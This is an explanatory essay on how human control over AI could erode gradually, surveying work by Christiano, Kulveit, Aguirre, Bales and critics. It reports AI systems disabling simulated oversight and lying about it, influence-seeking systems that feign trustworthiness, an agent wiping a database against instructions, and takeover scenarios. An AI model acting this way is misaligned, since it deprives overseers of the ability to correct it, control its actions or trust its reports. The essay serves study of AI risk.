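# Gradual loss of human control as AI systems outpace their overseers: arguments and timelines

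## What it means to control an AI system, and to lose control

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built, or can no longer steer their own affairs because of what those systems do. The best-known version is a sudden takeover by a machine that resists its makers. In a slower version, AI systems outpace their human supervisors, who cannot read all the output or fully understand the results, until supervision is mostly a formality. This slower loss happens without a single decisive event and doesn't require any system to resist human control.

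Whether the slow version is under way depends partly on what counts as control, and researchers use the word in several senses.

### Agents and their overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with little human input. A chatbot answers a question and waits, whereas an agent told to repair a fault in a company's billing software will search the code, change several files, run the tests, try again when they fail, and perhaps install the new version itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic capability as the ability to act autonomously, make and carry out plans, delegate tasks, use a wide variety of tools and reach goals despite obstacles. This definition is based only on outputs and effects, so it implies nothing about consciousness.

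The overseer is the person, institution or other AI system that supervises the agent. Overseers approve what the agent may do, such as which files it may access and whether it may take a risky step. They also monitor its work as it happens, correct it, and stop it if necessary. All of this takes understanding and time. Approval is of little use if the overseer cannot tell what a change will do, and a stop command helps only if it comes before the damage.

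Telling an agent not to do something gives less control than making it unable to do it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The playbook recommends giving a system only the tool permissions its task needs.

### A definition of control

Most definitions of loss of control describe the loss without defining control itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably reach them, where the goals are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls faster-than-light travel, because it is unattainable. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because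 luck is not reliable, and humanity does not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

On this view, control over an AI system matters as a means to whatever people want to get done, and people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges can no longer reliably do their jobs, even though no machine has taken charge of the court.

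The definition separates the entity that sets a goal (a person, a firm, a state) from the system, which is whatever the entity uses to reach that goal. Control has four requirements. Chin and colleagues illustrate much of their argument with a delivery company and its truck drivers, and they use this example to show all four requirements failing.

To stay in control, the company must be able to set goals and change them. Suppose it wants parcels to arrive on time at reasonable cost, and bad weather closes a road. It can then choose another means of transport or a later date, or cancel the run if the detour would cost more than the delivery earns. If it keeps ordering the driver down the closed road, it has lost control of the delivery even though its trucks all still work.

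Control also requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it, and intervening, over and over. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. For a driver, a failure at any one of these steps is enough to cause a crash. Sensing fails when low sun keeps the driver from seeing the road. Decision fails when the driver sees ice but keeps driving at the speed limit. Intervention fails when the driver sees an obstacle and decides to brake, but the brakes don't work.

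The next requirement is *requisite variety*. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated it in 1956 as a law that a system must have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A trucking company can send a replacement when one truck breaks down, but it has no response large enough when an earthquake keeps most of its drivers off the road. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do (intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (effective variety), and only effective variety counts. A company with plenty of trucks and a rule that half of them stay in the depot has intrinsic variety but may lack effective variety. Speed also matters, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater.

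Finally, the goals of the parts must align with the goal of the whole. Suppose a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver scans the barcode and keeps the parcel, and the company's records show that every parcel was delivered on time. From the driver's point of view, nothing has gone wrong, and he hasn't lost control of anything.

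More variety tends to mean less alignment. A driver with wide discretion can get around more obstacles but also has more ways to work against the company, and tight rules reduce both. Chin and colleagues connect this to what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which keeping control of a high-level goal can require giving up control lower down, as when a firm lets skilled staff find their own solutions. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent faces the same tradeoff.

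One objection to so broad a definition draws on social theorists who deny that anybody controls a political system or a public debate. They argue that outsiders can only perturb such systems and adapt to them. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions, which these theorists recommend, is already very close to control in their sense. That seems right, but the definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two observers can look at the same firm and disagree about whether it is in control. The definition is also broad enough to count a skid on a wet road as a small loss of control, so a further criterion is needed to separate the skid from the cases that worry people.

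### Whose control, and over what

Defining loss of control partly means specifying who has lost control of what. Chin and colleagues use a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" if goal g is plausible and system s can reliably achieve it. An entity controls goal g if it has at least one system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. A "yes" means only a high chance of success, because no system can counter every possible disturbance. A "yes" for one goal also does not imply a "yes" for another, even when one is part of the other. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep.

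Control is also relative to a particular person or group. If a driver steals the truck with everything in it, the driver is in control and the company is not. Similarly, a bank that can halt its AI loan-screening agent at any moment has kept control of the agent, but that does not help an applicant who cannot find out why the agent rejected her or get anyone to reconsider. The claim that "humanity" has lost or kept control of AI is therefore vague until the speaker specifies which people and what goal.

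Losing control over a lower-level goal may or may not lead to losing control over higher-level ones. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the collision ruptured five. Even then, Chin and colleagues point out, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have got the passengers to New York, though later than planned. The captain lost his ship and his life. The survivors lost their luggage and arrived late, but they still achieved the goals they cared about most.

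### Active and passive, sudden and accumulating

In *active* loss of control, an AI system works against its overseers, for instance by hiding its actions or disabling the tools they use to monitor it. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight even though no system resists them. Bengio and colleagues attribute the passive form to wide adoption, in which people rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other work that society depends on. They draw the distinction in a footnote, and their chapter on loss of control deals with the active form.

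Active and passive loss of control require different evidence. Active loss, on this account, requires systems able to undermine control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Researchers can look for the ability and the propensity in the laboratory, and have found simple instances of both. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it when confronted. That instruction is artificial, and experts disagree widely about how likely the severe scenarios are. Some expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. Passive loss requires no harmful propensity. It can happen with a perfectly honest system if the system is useful enough that people stop checking it. Tests that find no deception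 in a model therefore give reassurance about active loss but almost none about passive loss.

Loss of control also varies in speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) surveys the literature and contrasts *decisive* loss, an overt and quick takeover, with *accumulative* loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some event triggers the loss of control. Gradual disempowerment, in which human influence over economies, states and cultures declines as AI replaces human participation, is slow. Passive loss will usually be slow too, because habits of checking weaken over time. But a system that worked against its overseers could also undermine their control gradually.

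### Severity and persistence

Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that this could already cover a system that cheats on a test. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which excludes the wiped database.

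Stix and colleagues propose two scales instead. *Severity* is how many people an event affects, and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which requires both keeping the AI system from doing anything further and halting the process it has already set off. They compare halting the process to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up. The scales give three degrees. A *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and containing it may require major sacrifices. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

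A review of 130 works, done to place existing proposals on the scales, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. Four of those 12 end in extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure adapted from a United States government assessment of national risks.

The two concepts are more useful than the chart that goes with them. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the diagonal, and the chart cannot show a severe but brief disaster or a mild one that nobody can end. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to $30 billion, so none is a Deviation. They also left human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature. This omission matters for gradual loss of control, where each step may cost very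 little and the whole problem is that it is hard to reverse.

### How capable a system has to be

These arguments often refer to two kinds of future system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts at nearly all of them. Both definitions are contested. Some writers tie loss of control specifically to superintelligence, but others do not. Stix and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Chin and colleagues go further and hold that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. Their claim follows almost directly from their definition, but it does not imply that such losses are severe or hard to reverse.

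### Early statements of the worry

The concern is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. He thought people might keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at "strategic moments", but that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In the quoted passage, he does not explain how anyone would recognise those moments.

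In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, began with programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought people could eventually understand such machines, but that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when criticism is useless. People's effective control of their machines, he wrote, "may be nullified" by "the very slowness of our human actions".

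Wiener saw that a working off switch does not guarantee control. Human action depends on feedback, so people who can change a machine's course also need the information to know when and how to do it. He compared someone without that information to a patient with sound muscles who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. His commercial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In terms of the control loop, the owner could intervene throughout but failed at sensing. A machine can create this problem simply by being fast, even if it is no cleverer than its owner. Wiener concluded that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

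The British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better ones, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (the passage is reproduced in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*). This condition is odd because the overseers would be learning from the machine how to control it. Good still wanted the machine built, and the abstract of his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.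 He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

### AI systems in late 2026

For decades these arguments were about machines that did not exist. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and judged that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. As of December 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. An engineer who gives ten agents one such task each gets back at least ten working days' worth of output to check.

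## The argument that control erodes step by step

An engineer who gets back ten days' worth of work every day can slow the agents down, hire more reviewers, or accept most of the work unread. According to the argument for a gradual loss of control, competition pushes people towards accepting it unread, in one field after another, until they can no longer change course. The argument combines ideas from several writers and comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

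1. AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for one task after another.
2. People, firms and states that hand work to AI outcompete those that do not.
3. Overseers fall behind, at first because there is too much to check and later because they no longer understand it.
4. The means of taking control back weaken, so changing course becomes costly and eventually impossible.
5. People therefore lose control without anyone having chosen to give it up.

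Premises 1 and 2 show only that people will delegate, and people can delegate without losing control. A hospital director who can't perform an operation can still run a hospital. If control means reliably reaching one's goals, falling behind AI systems matters only when their work drifts from what people want and people cannot correct it. The argument therefore also needs a premise about what causes the drift, and its main versions differ mostly in that cause.

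### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

Premise 3 covers two separate problems, which an invented example can distinguish. A reviewer at a software firm reads 2,400 lines of code a day, a tenth of the 24,000 that the firm's AI agents write. The agents' output doubles every six months, so her share falls to 2.5% after one year, when they write 96,000 lines a day, and to about 0.6% after two, when they write 384,000. To have people read everything, the firm would need 10 reviewers at the start, 40 after one year and 160 after two.

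This is a volume gap, because the reviewer could understand any line she looked at. The firm can close it by hiring more reviewers or by slowing the agents down. It can also have her read a random sample, which would give a fairly good estimate of how often the agents make ordinary mistakes. Sampling is much worse at catching a single dangerous change. If a day's output contains one such line, her chance of reading it is 10% at the start and about 0.6% two years later.

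Now suppose the firm cuts the agents back to 2,400 lines a day and the reviewer reads every line. The agents have built a pricing system on mathematics she does not know. She can confirm that the code runs and passes its tests, but she can't tell whether the design will do what the firm wants in a market the tests did not cover. This is an understanding gap, and 160 reviewers with the same training would not close it. A month of study might close it, if a person can learn the mathematics in that time.

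When AI systems write more code than people can read, the people overseeing them tend to lose their understanding of it. Someone who has read 0.6% of a program doesn't know the rest well enough to judge even the part she is reviewing. Having another AI system do the first round of review solves the volume problem, but she then has to know whether the AI reviewer is right.

### Christiano's two routes to failure

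The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways of losing control in a widely discussed blog post, *What failure looks like* (2019). In both, people fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

His first route begins with the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A system that has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to increase someone's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and machine learning increases the advantage of those goals by searching through far more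 strategies than people could.

People would try to use this power by giving AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and over time the stand-ins would stop matching the real goals. Law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security would end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. For a while, people would notice such problems, improve the measures and forbid the worst abuses. Eventually these fixes would also become too complex for human reasoning, so people would leave them to trial and error too, which would still optimize for something easy to measure. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

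Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and there would be legitimate arguments about whether the aims AI systems in effect pursue are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

Christiano's second route involves systems that seek influence for themselves. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would try to score well in order to gain it, so its scores do not distinguish it from a system that simply does the job. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, which makes it more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so they may already be doing roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit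 from seeking influence.

Once such systems exist, they are hard to weed out. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy rewards them for seeming so, whether or not they are. Any method of suppressing them requires an overseer with more knowledge than they have. If only another AI can meet that requirement, it will have come from similar training and may have the same flaw. People who handle small failures well may also never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

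At first these systems would be useful and inoffensive. They become dangerous once society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing at once, because they then no longer gain by behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set off the collapse, so a slow build-up can end suddenly. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order, the automated forces ignore it, and the leaders' attempts to respond run into the same problem. One commenter complained that the post's wording leads readers to imagine a future without robot armies, when any army worth having by then would be robotic.

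### Why people might be unable to go back

In an interview for AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, "the ship has sailed", because people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce, which would be doing almost everything in the world, could stop them from changing the arrangement if it wanted to.

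The first reason works even if every system is obedient. *Human Control* (2023), a theoretical paper, calls a person *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever it is needed. An agent can make sure that she is vigilant, obey every request to shut down, and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If stopping it would do serious harm, a vigilant person has no need to ask. The paper therefore also considers *cautious* agents, for which

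E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Here π is the agent's policy, S = 0 means it shuts down, and U is how well things go for the human. If the agent shuts down, the human must not expect an outcome worse than zero, the line between benefit and harm.

The invented software firm would fail this test after a few years. It could switch off its AI, but nobody could then maintain the millions of lines of code that no person had read. People also lose the skills for a job when they stop doing it. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible than it may sound, since it doesn't require an AI that resists shutdown. However, firms already depend on electricity and on software they didn't write, and they manage this with spare capacity, backups and a choice of suppliers. Whether they would pay for similar safeguards against dependence on AI depends on how strong the pressure in premise 2 is.

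### Economies, states and cultures that no longer need people

In Christiano's account, AI systems go wrong because they pursue the wrong things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what happens to whole societies even if no AI system seeks power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving human interests partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot function without human labour and thought. This second influence is easy to miss, since nobody has seen a society without it. AI that replaces human participation weakens both kinds of influence, and may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did.

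People matter to the economy as workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, wages become a smaller share of income, so people direct a smaller share of spending, and firms have less reason to make what they want. AI systems also take over investment decisions. At first this might only be *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they could no longer secure even their basic needs.

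States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that mistreats its people risks strikes, falling revenue and troops who won't fire on a crowd. It has less to fear if it taxes the profits of AI companies and runs its offices and police with AI. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about oil states, whose rulers can do without the consent of taxpayers. The comparison also shows a limit, since Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil.

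Culture has so far depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so a culture that left its members unable to support themselves would not last long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a largely critical response, calls this argument one of the paper's strengths: cultural evolution has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but it loses that constraint once human labour is obsolete. AI systems could then produce and spread ideas that hold people's attention while harming them.

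Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could use one system to protect themselves from another for long, for instance by having the state preserve human jobs, because the three systems reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more workers. A state that gets less of its revenue from workers also has less reason to side with them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it.

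The argument's economic steps are its strongest, provided that AI does replace people in nearly everything. The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is weaker, since rich countries support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work. But these examples do not show how a state would treat a whole population it had no use for, because pensioners vote and have relatives who work and pay taxes.

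### Many small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) reaches catastrophe by another path. She contrasts "decisive" accounts of AI risk, which expect an abrupt disaster, with an accumulative one in which less severe harms erode economic and political systems until they collapse. Her scenario is called the "perfect storm MISTER". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, spells out the acronym:

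- manipulation by AI assistants and agents
- insecurity, covering digital attacks, biological threats and unreliable information
- surveillance and the erosion of trust
- economic destabilisation
- rights infringement

People get used to each problem as it slowly grows. The problems also make one another worse. For example, a population that trusts neither its news nor its government will cope badly with a wave of job losses or a cyberattack. Eventually, society collapses after a series of events that it could once have withstood.

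Unlike the numbered argument, Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in the irreversible collapse of society. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a productive economy that runs without people. Her scenario doesn't rely much on premise 1, since manipulation and surveillance can do damage even where people keep their jobs. But it supports premise 4, because people would need the weakened institutions to take back control.

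### Control Inversion

The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, makes the strongest claim. His paper *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that people could not control superintelligence at all, and that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly "absorb power" instead of granting it to people as a tool would. It follows, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025), that people will have unintentionally disempowered themselves even if AI does not kill them outright.

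Aguirre says "meaningful human control" requires that people can comprehend an AI system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that people could not have this control over a superintelligence.

The first argument is that control is inherently adversarial. It pits people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would eventually lose whatever constraints they began with. The second applies even if the system is perfectly aligned with its overseers. Its thinking would be so much faster and more complex than theirs that their control would be impossible or meaningless. The third is that companies build AI in a world where competitive races, economic pressure to delegate and the possibility that systems will spread on their own all work against careful control.

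Aguirre illustrates the speed problem with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly expanding company. For every five-day week the executive works, the company goes through 250 working days, or about a year. Even if the staff are loyal, their reports are out of date by the time the executive has read them, and the executive's instructions arrive months too late.

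This comparison illustrates premise 3 well, though real companies offer a partial answer. Shareholders may meet once a year and understand little of the business, but they keep some control because auditors and directors work at the company's pace and report to the shareholders. AI auditors might do the same for slow human owners, if the owners had reason to trust them. The comparison also shows how demanding the five properties are. No president fully comprehends a government, yet most presidents get some of what they want from it. So a system could fail Aguirre's test while people kept control in the broader sense of reliably reaching their goals. Aguirre would presumably reply that a president's officials are people, with roughly the same speed and intelligence as the president.

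Aguirre expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be much faster than people commonly assume, because even modestly superhuman systems could improve themselves in several ways. In his account, gradual delegation explains how people reach that step unprepared.

### Whether the argument needs misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its operators intended. Christiano's second route clearly requires such systems, and it counts as active loss of control because they eventually work against their overseers. His first route requires misalignment only in a milder sense: the systems pursue the measures people gave them and manipulate people when that improves their scores, but they need not seek power.

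Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require any individual system to be misaligned, because the economy as a whole could stop serving most people even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. The harms Kasirzadeh lists can come from people misusing AI systems that follow instructions, or from companies pursuing revenue. Only the first of Aguirre's three arguments depends on a conflict between people and the system.

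*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes part of this. It agrees that people could lose power without AI explicitly seeking it, but argues that the paths Kulveit and colleagues describe still depend on misaligned AI and are much less worrying than power-seeking systems. This objection has some force, because if everyone had an AI adviser that truly served their interests, the advisers would warn people that they were losing influence and help them do something about it.

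But a warning doesn't remove the competition. Even if a firm's adviser correctly predicts that the whole industry is heading somewhere its owners will regret, the firm will still have to match its rivals' prices next month. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that AI may outcompete people partly because it pursues the directions it is given more ruthlessly, which would make its obedience part of the problem. The central disagreement is over how much AI advisers would help people make and keep agreements with their competitors. Governments with excellent advisers have still entered arms races, which suggests that good advice is not always enough.

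### Slow adoption and many points of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against premises 1 and 2 in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting those products adopted across the economy. They argue that adoption can happen only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors, for example, saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked, which took decades. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

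Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there are options between a human who approves every step and a system that runs without oversight. Firms can audit AI systems, monitor them, restrict what they can access, and install automatic cut-outs like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They doubt that competition favours recklessness, because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. The self-driving car industry is consistent with this view. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise's owner later gave up the robotaxi business, while its rival Waymo expanded.

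This is the most practical of the objections, and it seriously weakens any version of the argument in which delegation happens everywhere at once. It weakens the numbered argument less, because that argument contains no dates. Slow adoption would give overseers more time, but this would help only if they used it to catch up. Adoption has also been fast where there are few barriers, as in programming at the leading AI companies.

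The point about bad business works best for failures that people can see, such as a car injuring someone, which makes the news. In Christiano's first scenario, the figures that customers and regulators look at keep improving, so there is nothing obvious to punish. The extra human controllers also face the volume gap. If output grows faster than the workforce that checks it, each controller oversees more every year. Automatic cut-outs respond only to the kinds of trouble that somebody anticipated.

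### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that these scenarios describe society wrongly. He examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues in detail and finds that all their feedback loops are self-reinforcing, so each harm makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts them. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic while people passively watch.

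Jedlička draws on several social sciences to explain why he expects resistance. People act on how they interpret events, so a widespread belief that AI threatens them can have large effects even if it is mistaken, just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom try to restore it. Workers have also revolted against new machinery before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may be better able to organise, since many of them are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their autonomy to it.

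He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party might control deployment more tightly than the United States does. He uses the term "social singularity" for the possibility that the *expectation* of superhuman AI disrupts society enough to redirect or even stop the technology before it arrives.

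The criticism that the scenarios are too smooth seems right, but the charge that they ignore resistance is only partly fair. Christiano, whom Jedlička does not discuss, includes popular pressure for reform and states that try to slow down, and explains why he expects both to fail. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect security forces enhanced by AI to contain it. Jedlička acknowledges this but complains that they treat the matter only in passing.

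More importantly, people can resist a technology without regaining control of it. Jedlička himself writes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. His history of weapons supports the same point, since the success of the atomic bomb project helped create a military-industrial complex that drove more weapons research. A conflict over AI, or between countries with different AI policies, could likewise push governments to automate their armies faster. Divergence between countries may let some keep more control than others, but it also creates the rivalry that premise 2 depends on.

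Jedlička grants that some paths may end in disempowerment, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that past escapes from technological traps do not guarantee future ones. He also does not specify when his mechanisms would be strong enough to matter. His paper gives good reason to expect a more turbulent path, but much less reason to expect a particular outcome.

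### Whether law could protect people

Another reply is that weaker parties do not need to be as powerful as stronger ones if the law protects them. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care less about giving robots human values and more about sharing a legal system with them. Retired people are often wealthy and contribute little labour, yet the young do not rob them, because the laws that protect the old also protect everyone else. Advanced AI systems would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and if human property depended on the same rules, taking it would put those rules at risk.

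This gives AI systems a selfish reason to leave people alone, so it does not require them to be kind. It would work best if AI systems and people depended on the same courts and contracts. But rules can change, or mean less in practice, without anyone openly breaking them. Governments make the laws, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to write laws in their favour. Companies can also use their wealth to get the laws they want.

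People can lose control without losing their property. In Christiano's scenario, investors keep their shares but can no longer accomplish anything with them. Courts would face the oversight problem too, because a judge has to understand a dispute to decide it. If AI systems write the contracts, argue the cases and advise the judges, legal protection depends on whether someone can tell that the systems are doing this properly. Law therefore looks more promising as a way to keep people fed and housed than as a way to keep them in control.

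### What people would actually lose

This difference between living well and being in charge is central to the work of the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it, and distinguishes three forms of loss. *Domination* means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food, shelter or company. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity no longer has much influence over the direction of civilisation.

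Bales shows that AI systems can gain power without people losing out, because power *to* do things doesn't have to come from power *over* someone else. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes rich and influential, and patients gain as well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, is about power *to* do things. The argument needs further steps to show that humans would be disempowered.

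AI systems might seek power over people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this applies only to systems within a certain range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weak systems could not dominate people, while very strong ones would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. An AI system might also do better by trading with people than by using force, since people would fight back, perhaps with help from other AI systems. But systems outside the zone could still do harm by taking resources that people need. That danger is greatest if their goals are *broadly scoped*, meaning that more is always better, over vast scales and long periods.

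The case for radical disempowerment therefore relies on strong assumptions about what AI systems will want and how capable they will be. Bales lists ten claims that bear on it, not all of which have to be true, and judges the existing arguments for them speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

These conclusions are about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. Bales mentions that AI might instead make the world too complex for people to understand or shape. He calls this a form of disempowerment worth thinking about but sets it aside. His categories are still useful here. The gradual argument's premises most directly support a conclusion of disenfranchisement, since people who cannot follow or reverse what their institutions do have little say over where those institutions are going. Those people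 might still be rich, healthy and free to spend their days as they like. Incapacitation would require something more, such as the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe or the social collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Bales also leaves open whether losing influence is always bad, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. In one of his examples, which some would not call disempowerment, people keep a flourishing Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

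He addresses the question that matters most for the gradual argument only in a few footnotes. There he suggests that many AI systems with modest goals, each taking a little power or a few resources, could together do what he otherwise expects only from systems with unlimited ambitions. He compares them to locusts, which can strip a field although no single insect eats much. He writes that working out when this would happen would require a separate paper.

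## How bounded useful systems differ from superintelligence

Whether many modest AI systems can add up to a loss of control depends partly on what each one can do. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any human can. The biologists who use it still have no trouble controlling it, because it can only return a predicted shape, which they can test in the laboratory or ignore.

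AlphaFold is a bounded system, meaning that its makers limit its domain, autonomy or means of action so that people can predict its effects. Superintelligence differs from it mainly in breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, rules out AlphaFold as a superintelligence because it excels in a single domain. The report sets an unusually high bar. On virtually every kind of task, a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it should finish perhaps ten times sooner. Supporters of bounded systems think people can get most of what they want from AI without building superintelligence.

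### Ways of limiting a system

One way to bound a system is to restrict its domain. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts an airline's customer-support agent, which can use only reservation tools such as ticket lookup and refunds, with agents that watch a computer's screen and control its keyboard and mouse. The airline agent's limit is weaker than AlphaFold's, because AlphaFold learned only protein structure, while the language model inside a support agent may have learned a good deal about chemistry or computer security but has no way to use it in that job.

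Autonomy is how much a system does before a person has to step in. An airline, for example, might let its AI agent pay refunds of up to $100 and send larger claims to the staff. This keeps people involved in the decisions that matter most, but it takes up their time.

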